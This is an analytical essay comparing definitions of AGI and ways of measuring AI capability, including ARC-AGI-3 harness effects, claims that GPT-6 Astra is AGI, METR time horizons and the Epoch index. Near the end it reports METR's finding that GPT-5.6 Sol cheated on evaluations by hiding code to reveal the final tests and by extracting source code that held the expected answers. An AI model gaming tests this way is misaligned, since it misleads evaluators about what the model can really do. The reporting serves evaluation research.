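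Unevenness within a faculty may be common. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) looks for it within a single broad ability by comparing general with scientific creativity and one scientific topic with another. A faculty score would average such differences away. Burnell and colleagues don't specify how to combine tasks, but they mention a simple aggregate and item-response models such as the Rasch model. An item-response model would at least let evaluators check whether a single number fits the tasks within a faculty, as the Swiss researchers did when they found that descriptors for reading didn't fit with those for speaking. Whatever the method, the profile should show the uncertainty in its scores, because an AI system can give very different answers to the same task on different attempts.

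Tools are another unresolved problem. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and people use them together. But a system that can search the internet may answer a history question without remembering anything, so the test would measure search rather than memory. The intelligence attributed to a model would also depend on its harness, the software that passes it inputs, tools and memory during a test. Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the test still wouldn't measure memory. Evaluators will have to decide for each task whether to allow tools.

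The framework does not treat creativity as a faculty, because judgments of quality are subjective and depend on the field. It does cover some of the abilities involved, such as cognitive flexibility and generating new scientific hypotheses. According to Observer, Hassabis, who heads the company that produced the framework, expects the breakthrough to AGI to coincide with "true creativity", including the ability to ask the right scientific questions. A system could therefore have an excellent profile and still fall short of what he regards as AGI.

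A profile gives an overall ranking of two systems only if one is ahead on every faculty. Otherwise someone still has to weight the faculties.

A good profile also doesn't establish that a system will do a particular job well. A system that can't plan would plausibly struggle with long projects, but Burnell and colleagues write that researchers still need to demonstrate such connections. The profile omits response speed and the system's *propensities*, such as its willingness to take risks. Anyone who deploys a system for a specific purpose still has to test it on that work from start to finish.

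### Uses since March 2026

The profiles published with the framework are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues considered the benchmarks available at the time insufficient for a reliable assessment. Many of the good ones were public, and there were large gaps in the coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

To help fill these gaps, DeepMind organised a competition with Kaggle, a platform for data scientists. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced $200,000 in prizes for tests of those four faculties and executive functions. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April, with results due on 1 June. One entrant's account, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), describes a benchmark for executive functions. Such entries contribute to the first stage of the protocol, but a representative sample of people has to take the same tests before the entries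 can support a profile.

*Gubernaut* (July 2026) applies the taxonomy to a controller that developers can add to an AI agent. It claims to have measured the controller's effect on two faculties and to have behavioural evidence for a third. It attributes perception, attention and memory to architecture, and generation, reasoning and problem solving to the underlying model. It leaves learning out of scope. Used as a checklist, the taxonomy makes it easy to see how much the study did not measure. But the study was designed to find out what one component changes in an agent, which doesn't show how the whole agent compares with people.

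## Competing specifications of AGI and their verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

DeepMind illustrated its cognitive framework with invented profiles and did not score a real system. Other researchers and companies have written definitions of AGI that include a pass mark, a score for an actual model, or both. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and both OpenAI's president and the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train the model, said that AGI had arrived. These definitions can be used to check that claim.

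### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from people's results on many tests. It examines AI systems with adapted versions of the tests psychologists give to people, and makes each ability worth ten points.

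| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total of 57 points leaves 43 to go, but that gap depends on the equal weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose to give priority to breadth. If storing memories counted for 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5 would score 44. The method also doesn't ensure that the last ten points are as hard to gain as the first ten.

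A high total can also hide a serious gap. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90, but its users would have to brief it again every day. Only a score of 100 clearly satisfies the definition, because the system has then matched the adult on all ten abilities, whatever their weights.

The project's page lists total scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but not for Astra, which came out 13 months after GPT-5. Astra's score is unknown until someone runs the tests.

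### Economic value

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is closer to an engineering target than a list of mental abilities is, because customers can tell whether paid work is any good. However, it is difficult to decide what counts as most economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, says in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward.

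In a hypothetical economy, sixty workers do care and manual work for $20,000 a year each, and forty do office work for $60,000 each. A system that outperforms people at all the office work and none of the rest covers 40 percent of the jobs but 67 percent of the wages, so it counts as AGI if work is measured by wages but not if it is measured by jobs. If competition from the system then drives office pay down to $20,000, office work's share of wages falls to 40 percent, and the system no longer counts as AGI by either measure, even though its abilities haven't changed.

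OpenAI has benchmarks for some kinds of work. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* describes one that OpenAI added after Astra's release, which covers everyday tasks such as shopping and meal planning. OpenAI surveyed about 4,000 people, and about 100 users then wrote the tasks and marking rubrics. Astra scored 80 percent, against 49.3 percent for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The tasks are well specified, but they are not a sample of all paid work, because users chose things they wanted an assistant to do. The score also measures how well the model satisfied the rubrics, whereas the charter calls for a comparison with people.

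OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once contained a much more exact threshold. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026) recounts its history. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, it became OpenAI's preferred commercial partner for every model up to, but not including, AGI. Reports at the time said that OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when AGI had been reached. The 2023 contract defined AGI as a technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, according to a 2024 report in The Information.

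This definition is the easiest to grade because an accountant can check a profit. But "could generate" requires a forecast, and profit depends on prices and costs as well as on what a system can do. OpenAI was far short of the required profit in 2025, when it reportedly burned through $8 billion in cash on $13 billion in revenue.

In October 2025 the two companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. By September 2026 the clause seems to have gone. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, its president, Greg Brockman, said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler quotes this from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. If Brockman is right, OpenAI no longer needs anyone outside the company to agree before it declares AGI.

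Financial markets provide an indirect check on the economic definition. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the economist Basil Halperin expects an AI that speeds up growth to raise real interest rates (rates after inflation) by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, which Halperin attributes partly to spending on data centres, but Astra added little to the rise. Investors could be wrong about Astra, but few seem to have concluded that machines were about to take over most paid work.

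### Learning efficiency and ARC-AGI-3

The AI researcher François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a system gets no credit for what it already knows. The ARC Prize foundation runs his series of tests, called ARC-AGI. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn anything a person can learn, with no more effort than a person needs.

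ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. About 500 members of the public played the games first, and ARC Prize used their results to set a baseline for each level, roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the benchmark, gives the scoring rule:

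level score = (baseline actions / system's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 100 scores (10/100)², or 1 percent, and one that takes 20 scores 25 percent. The maximum score for a level is 115 percent.

The squaring makes an overall percentage hard to interpret. If every level counted equally, a system could score 63 percent by finishing every level with 26 percent more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on 63 percent of the levels and failing the rest. The average person doesn't score 100 percent either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. People who failed a level don't affect its baseline, and the squaring greatly reduces slow players' scores.

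The harness around the model affects the score even more. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI complained in July that this understated its models' ability. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the history grew long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarised long histories. With it, the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

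ARC Prize tested Astra both ways on unpublished games. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations, much as OpenAI's version does. The "reasoning effort" setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
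| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the effort setting makes almost no difference. Astra does better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many reports compare this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that the outlet had made the same comparison. On that harness, the improvement is from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still very large.

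ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses measure different things, and now publishes both results. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same interface. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people. A human player remembers why she made her last move, and would probably do much worse if she had to rely on written notes after every turn. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and Astra has not done so.

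With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out how a game behaves, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people, even in games they solved.

ARC Prize nevertheless writes that it is "not claiming that [GPT-6 Astra] is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that saturating the benchmark would not prove a system was AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. The benchmark therefore has a scoring rule but no pass mark for AGI. ARC Prize keeps building new tests as systems improve, much as Morris and colleagues hoped to do with their living benchmark.

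The result also depends on measuring efficiency by the number of actions. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet, or use huge amounts of computing power for a simple query. A model can take few actions and still fail Bach's standard.

### Ten tasks, eight to pass

At the end of 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a researcher who had left OpenAI that year, made a bet on ten tasks that AI might or might not be able to do by the end of 2027. Seven of them call for competence:

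- follow a new film and laugh in the right places
- read a new novel and answer questions about its characters
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- write legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code to a plain-language description
- convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

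The other three are to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay and make a Nobel-calibre discovery. The pass mark is eight. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Marcus and Brundage consider eight successes strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

When Astra came out, Marcus wrote in *On Progress Toward AGI* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Some published results are relevant but don't settle the matter. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games, but those are small puzzles, and the game task covers almost any game. According to AGI Society, OpenAI also used Astra to formalise and check a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. This was only one proof, and the formalisation task covers arbitrary proofs. It doesn't count as a Nobel-calibre discovery by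 Astra either, because a different and more capable OpenAI model had produced the proof.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The scoring supports this objection because hardly anyone could do all seven competence tasks, and anyone who did would still need a prize-worthy book, film or discovery to pass. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" definition concrete, but the bet is older than that definition, and almost no well-educated adult would pass. Passing would be strong evidence of general ability, but failing is much weaker evidence against it.

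### The claims of September 2026

Brockman made his claim to reporters as Astra launched on 3 September. "I do leave it up to the reader to decide," he said, and then, "I think we're there." The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports this alongside a second OpenAI definition of AGI, systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Johnson objects that nobody has specified which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fortune (2026) reports that he connected the new era with computer use, the ability to operate ordinary software as a person does.

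He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next. He added that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". In an interview earlier in the year, he had put himself at "70 to 80% there". R&D World took this to mean how close AI was to AGI, but he gave no unit for that distance, and the words could equally describe how convinced he was.

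Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted on X on 6 September: "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years. AGI has arrived" (quoted in PYMNTS, *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*). Roytburg counts this as his third such declaration. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him how soon an AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." He then pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable, and put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building another Nvidia at zero.

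Fridman's test is odd, but anyone could recognise a company that passed it. Huang's September post doesn't mention it. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this stays hypothetical until somebody does it. Huang's remarks are also inconsistent. TechSpot reports that on Nvidia's latest earnings call he had called the AGI milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks.

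Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Nvidia sells the chips, so it has an obvious interest in the excitement. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, noted on 10 September that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It then assessed Astra against many proposed tests, beginning with Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. For that test it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. It concluded that Astra's results were evidence on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, that nobody had evaluated Astra directly on others, and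 that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". In December he predicted that the company's next models would be the smartest known thing in the universe. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports no test for this claim either.

### Verdicts by specification

By some definitions, AGI existed before the September claims. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks generality is separate from level of intelligence, so a system can be general and still rather stupid. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

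| Specification | Pass mark | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality of language models (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Does things outside its direct training | Models of 2023 already qualified | Met |
| Psychometric battery | 100 points, by implication | Published totals are for GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Untested |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Benchmarks for selected tasks | Untested as a whole |
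| OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans" | None stated | Brockman's opinion | Cannot be graded |
| Reported Microsoft clause | $100 billion in profits | OpenAI still losing money in 2025 | Not met, and no longer in force |
| ARC Prize's definition | None; ARC-AGI-3 covers part of it | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | ARC Prize does not claim AGI |
| Marcus-Brundage tasks | 8 of 10 | No successes that Marcus knew of | Not met, but no full trial |
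| Fridman's company test | A business worth $1 billion | No known attempt | Untested |
| Bach's efficiency standard | Learns and reasons better from far less data | Trained on more than 100,000 chips | Not met |

Astra clearly meets only one of these definitions, which is so permissive that its predecessors met it three years earlier. It clearly fails two, which concern OpenAI's profits and the resources behind the model. For most of the others, nobody has done the test. More evidence could show whether Astra meets several of these definitions, but not which of them is the right definition of AGI.

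*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compared definitions of AGI more systematically and also found that they disagreed. It sorted them into five families by what they count as an achievement, then applied each family to the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It found that this was enough to qualify as AGI under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychometric tests or learning efficiency. The economic definitions could not settle the claim without evidence that AI was replacing labour.

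This support is weak because one author chose the definitions, sorted them and did the scoring, and the preprint relies on sources from 2024 and 2025, before Astra existed. The result was also partly predetermined, because a claim about outperforming people on tasks suits a definition based on task performance. The preprint's questions about authority are more useful. Aguilera Briones asks who wrote a definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check it and who may change it. For Brockman's claim, the answer to most of these questions is OpenAI.

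### Two narrower rungs

OpenAI made two other claims about its systems in September that were easier to examine, because it had described what the system must do.

One concerns hacking. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and Astra is the first model the company has placed there. Axios describes the condition as the potential to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The Next Web says the model must find and build working exploits against hardened systems with no human help. A model that needed an occasional hint would meet the first description but not the second. But both specify a task, a kind of environment and a limit on human help, which is much of what a mission supplies to a readiness level. A tester could set up a hardened system and check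 whether the model can exploit it.

The other is the "automated research intern", a goal OpenAI announced in October 2025. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 6 September, in a post titled *Research acceleration*, the company said that by its own measurements it had reached this goal. Help Net Security reported that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. Whether this counts against the claim depends on how much help "under human direction" allows, and an outsider would need OpenAI's records to judge.

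OpenAI graded itself in both cases. The US government looked at Astra before its release, but The Next Web notes that the arrangement was voluntary, that the release did not require officials' approval, and that OpenAI's own classification remains the binding one.

Of OpenAI's two self-assessments, the one about the Critical level deserves more trust. OpenAI slowed Astra's release for extra safety testing once it suspected the model could reach that level, and it blocked the most advanced cyber capabilities in the versions it sold. A company has commercial reasons to avoid such a grade, although the grade also makes the model look powerful. Independent checking would be more valuable for the claim that OpenAI reached its research intern goal on schedule, because that result was simply good news for the company.

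### Whether a vague target is still useful

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AGI Is Not a Milestone* that no threshold of capability will bring sudden economic or social effects, because those effects depend on how quickly people and firms adopt a technology. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore not help businesses and governments decide what to do next.

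The events of September mostly fit this view. Brockman's announcement triggered no contract or law, and real interest rates hardly moved. OpenAI did change how it released Astra, but because of the Critical cyber level. The argument is weaker as a claim about influence, since Musser credits the term with steering trillions of dollars in investment. Still, a term can influence investment without marking any real change in what machines can do.

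Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues that a vague destination gives a clear direction from far away, and that people dispute its exact location only as they get closer. On this view, the disputes over Astra are what one should expect from a useful but imprecise goal, and they don't show that the goal was meaningless.

Simple geometry supports him. Suppose travellers disagree about which of two towns, ten kilometres apart, they should go to. From 500 kilometres away, the towns are only about one degree apart, so the disagreement hardly affects the route. From ten kilometres away, they are about 53 degrees apart, and the travellers have to choose. AI research in 2015 was roughly like the travellers at 500 kilometres, because better language, reasoning and learning would have been progress by nearly any definition of AGI.

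Progress between models is still fairly easy to recognise. Astra beats earlier OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, on the everyday tasks and on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test on which Fortune reports that Astra scored 100 percent and Sol 78.5 percent. These results rank the models, but Irving's argument gives no grounds for using them to measure the distance left to AGI.

The argument also works only while the competing definitions of AGI are close to one another compared with how far away they all are. Some differ mainly in how much progress they require. Astra is well past Agüera y Arcas's threshold and some way short of Marcus and Brundage's. Other definitions require different kinds of progress. Making Astra cheaper to run could bring OpenAI closer to $100 billion in profits but would not improve the model's ability to learn. Giving it a lasting memory might raise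 both its psychometric score and its running costs. A research team choosing between these two projects needs a more specific goal than AGI.

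## Capability scales with no top rung

Researchers can compare models without settling what AGI is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, grades a model by how long the tasks it completes would take a person. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and Lexin Zhou and colleagues rate what each test question demands. None of these scales has a highest level that a system is meant to reach.

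### Time horizons

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to do the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It uses estimates where it has no reliable times. Training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes. Among the longest tasks is a payment-processing program that took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes, according to Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph*.

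The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of the task's length, so each doubling counts as one equal step. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^(β / ln 2))

Here β is the drop in the log-odds of success each time the task doubles in length.

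Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50 percent success and 27 minutes at 80 percent on METR's original set of tasks. The two horizons are 3.42 doublings apart. At 80 percent the odds are four to one, and the logarithm of four is 1.386, so β, the change in log-odds per doubling, is 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41. A 16-hour task is 1.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes, which puts the log-odds of success at −0.70. If the curve holds that far out, the model would complete about 33 percent of 16-hour tasks. Even with a 50 percent horizon of nearly five hours, it would still fail about a fifth of the tasks that take a person half an hour.

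The choice of 50 or 80 percent can change a comparison a great deal. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's horizons for GPT-5 on the same tasks as about two and a quarter hours at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Opus 4.5 therefore had twice GPT-5's horizon at 50 percent and almost the same horizon at 80 percent. The fitted curves cross at tasks of about 20 minutes, and GPT-5 does better on shorter tasks. The Rasch model rules this out, but METR's curves can cross because each model has its own slope. The crossing may be noise, given the uncertainty in the readings, but "twice as capable" would still be a poor summary of the difference.

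METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Extending the Opus 4.5 curve to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but this is a guess because there is hardly any data in that range.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a machine. Marcus considers it a flawed premise, and METR's results partly support him. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than task length must explain most of that variation.

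### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Two laboratories may test their models on different benchmarks, and 70 percent on an easy benchmark may be less impressive than 30 percent on a hard one. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. It uses an item-response model, in the same family as the Rasch model:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

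C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the published scores at once. Models tested on several benchmarks link the benchmarks to one another, much as shared items linked the Swiss questionnaires.

The zero is arbitrary, as on the Rasch scale, and so is the unit size. Epoch fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Epoch's published scores are 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 167 for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026).

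How much one point changes a test score depends on the benchmark. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1 per point, the model would predict scores of about 8 percent for GPT-4, 50 percent for GPT-5 and 85 percent for Astra. With a slope of 0.2, the predictions would be about 1, 50 and 97 percent.

Analysts use the index to measure the speed of progress. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, in a report on Anthropic, found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi adds that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and no change in the underlying rate. The acceleration is clear when analysts include the company's unreleased models.

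"Twice as fast" compares two differences, which makes sense only on a scale with equal steps. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, because every measure records something related to capability but not identical with it. A point on the index always changes the log-odds on a given benchmark by the same amount, but it is a further assumption that each point represents the same amount of capability. On a benchmark of unsolved research problems, going from 1 percent to 10 percent would add about as many points as going from 50 percent to 92 percent. A laboratory that had never solved such a problem might value the first gain far more, or might regard it as a fluke.

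Lewis's objection is much weaker against rankings, because a model that scores higher on a wide range of benchmarks is probably more capable at what they test, however far apart the points are.

### Demand scales

Someone who plans to use a model usually wants to know whether it will succeed at a particular job. A horizon or an index value predicts this only crudely, because two tasks of the same length or overall difficulty may need quite different abilities. Zhou and colleagues designed the scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* to predict whether a model will succeed at a particular task.

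Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding what another person thinks. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+". The rubric describes each level and gives examples, so a rater can place a question without knowing how any AI system performed on it. They used GPT-4o to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks, and compared a sample of its ratings with human judgments.

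These written descriptions define the levels, so a question that needs level 3 reasoning stays at level 3 whichever other questions are in the test. But a benchmark's difficulty on the Epoch index comes from models' scores, so it can change as new results come in.

A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which its success rate falls to 50 percent. Comparing a model's profile of abilities with a question's demands helps explain why the model failed. Zhou and colleagues also trained a separate program on the demand ratings and on past successes and failures. About 88 percent of the time, it correctly predicted whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed on a question. It was less accurate when a whole benchmark was new to it.

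An accuracy of 88 percent is less impressive for a model that succeeds on most questions, since always predicting success would also do well. Still, predicting results on unfamiliar questions is a demanding test because the predictions could have been wrong, so accuracy there is better evidence that the ratings capture something real than a good fit to old scores would be.

### When the tasks run out

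An open-ended scale still depends on a finite set of tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks a model can do and others it can't, so that it can set lower and upper bounds on the model's ability. As models improve, they stop failing any of the tasks, and METR can no longer set an upper bound.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and more than doubled the number estimated to take at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the others. On the new set, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 170 to 729. (METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March, so this is not a current value.)

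The extra tasks soon became inadequate for measuring the newest models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

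Five tasks can establish little. A model that completes two of them has a success rate of 40 percent, and one more success raises the rate to 60 percent. With the slope of the Opus 4.5 curve, that change in the log-odds corresponds to two doublings, so a single success would quadruple a horizon based on these tasks alone. The full calculation also uses the shorter tasks, but they provide little information about a model's limit when it completes nearly all of them.

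In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In some tasks the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the final tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Depending on how METR counts these attempts, the model's time horizon is either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, and METR considers neither figure reliable. Better tests might prevent the cheating, but the range is also wide because METR has so few long tasks with which to set an upper limit.

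The Epoch index has a similar weakness. On the hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 0.1, an increase from 50 to 52 percent corresponds to less than one point of capability, but an increase from 97 to 99 percent corresponds to 11 points. A few wrongly marked questions could account for the second increase. A perfect score is worse, because under the formula no finite capability would produce it. Epoch can continue the index only while researchers write benchmarks that the best models still fail.

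Demand scales can reach their limit in two ways. A test may contain too few questions at the top levels to estimate a strong model's ability. The rubrics may also fail to separate the hardest questions, because "5+" covers everything from level 5 upwards. Someone would then have to describe a level 6 and find questions at that level.

METR has tried to extend its range. In November it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. When models designed new AI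 evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Open-ended tasks can also measure capability without a top rung, because nobody can finish them. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR turned the contest into a measure called the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it.

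METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, on each one-percent speedup. It gave six models an already fast version of the program and up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. A measure like this remains useful after a model passes the test, but it covers only one kind of research. The estimate of what people spend is also very uncertain, partly because most of the contestants' time went into ideas that failed.

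### The task mix as an unstated target

Enlarging the test set also changed METR's results for models it had already measured:

| Model | Horizon on original tasks (minutes) | Horizon on larger set (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

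The models keep the same order on the larger task set, but the gaps between them change. Opus 4.5's horizon falls from 2.1 times GPT-5's on the original tasks to 1.5 times on the larger set. The estimated doubling time for the best models' horizon since 2023 also falls, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It concluded that it needed to define more clearly which tasks it wanted to measure performance on.

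A spacecraft's mission determines which tests matter. METR has no such mission, so its choice of tasks determines which abilities count. Nearly all the tasks in the January set involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. A model that became much better at negotiating contracts would gain nothing on this scale. A company that wanted a higher reading would have the fairly definite goal of building a model that can complete long software tasks with checkable answers.

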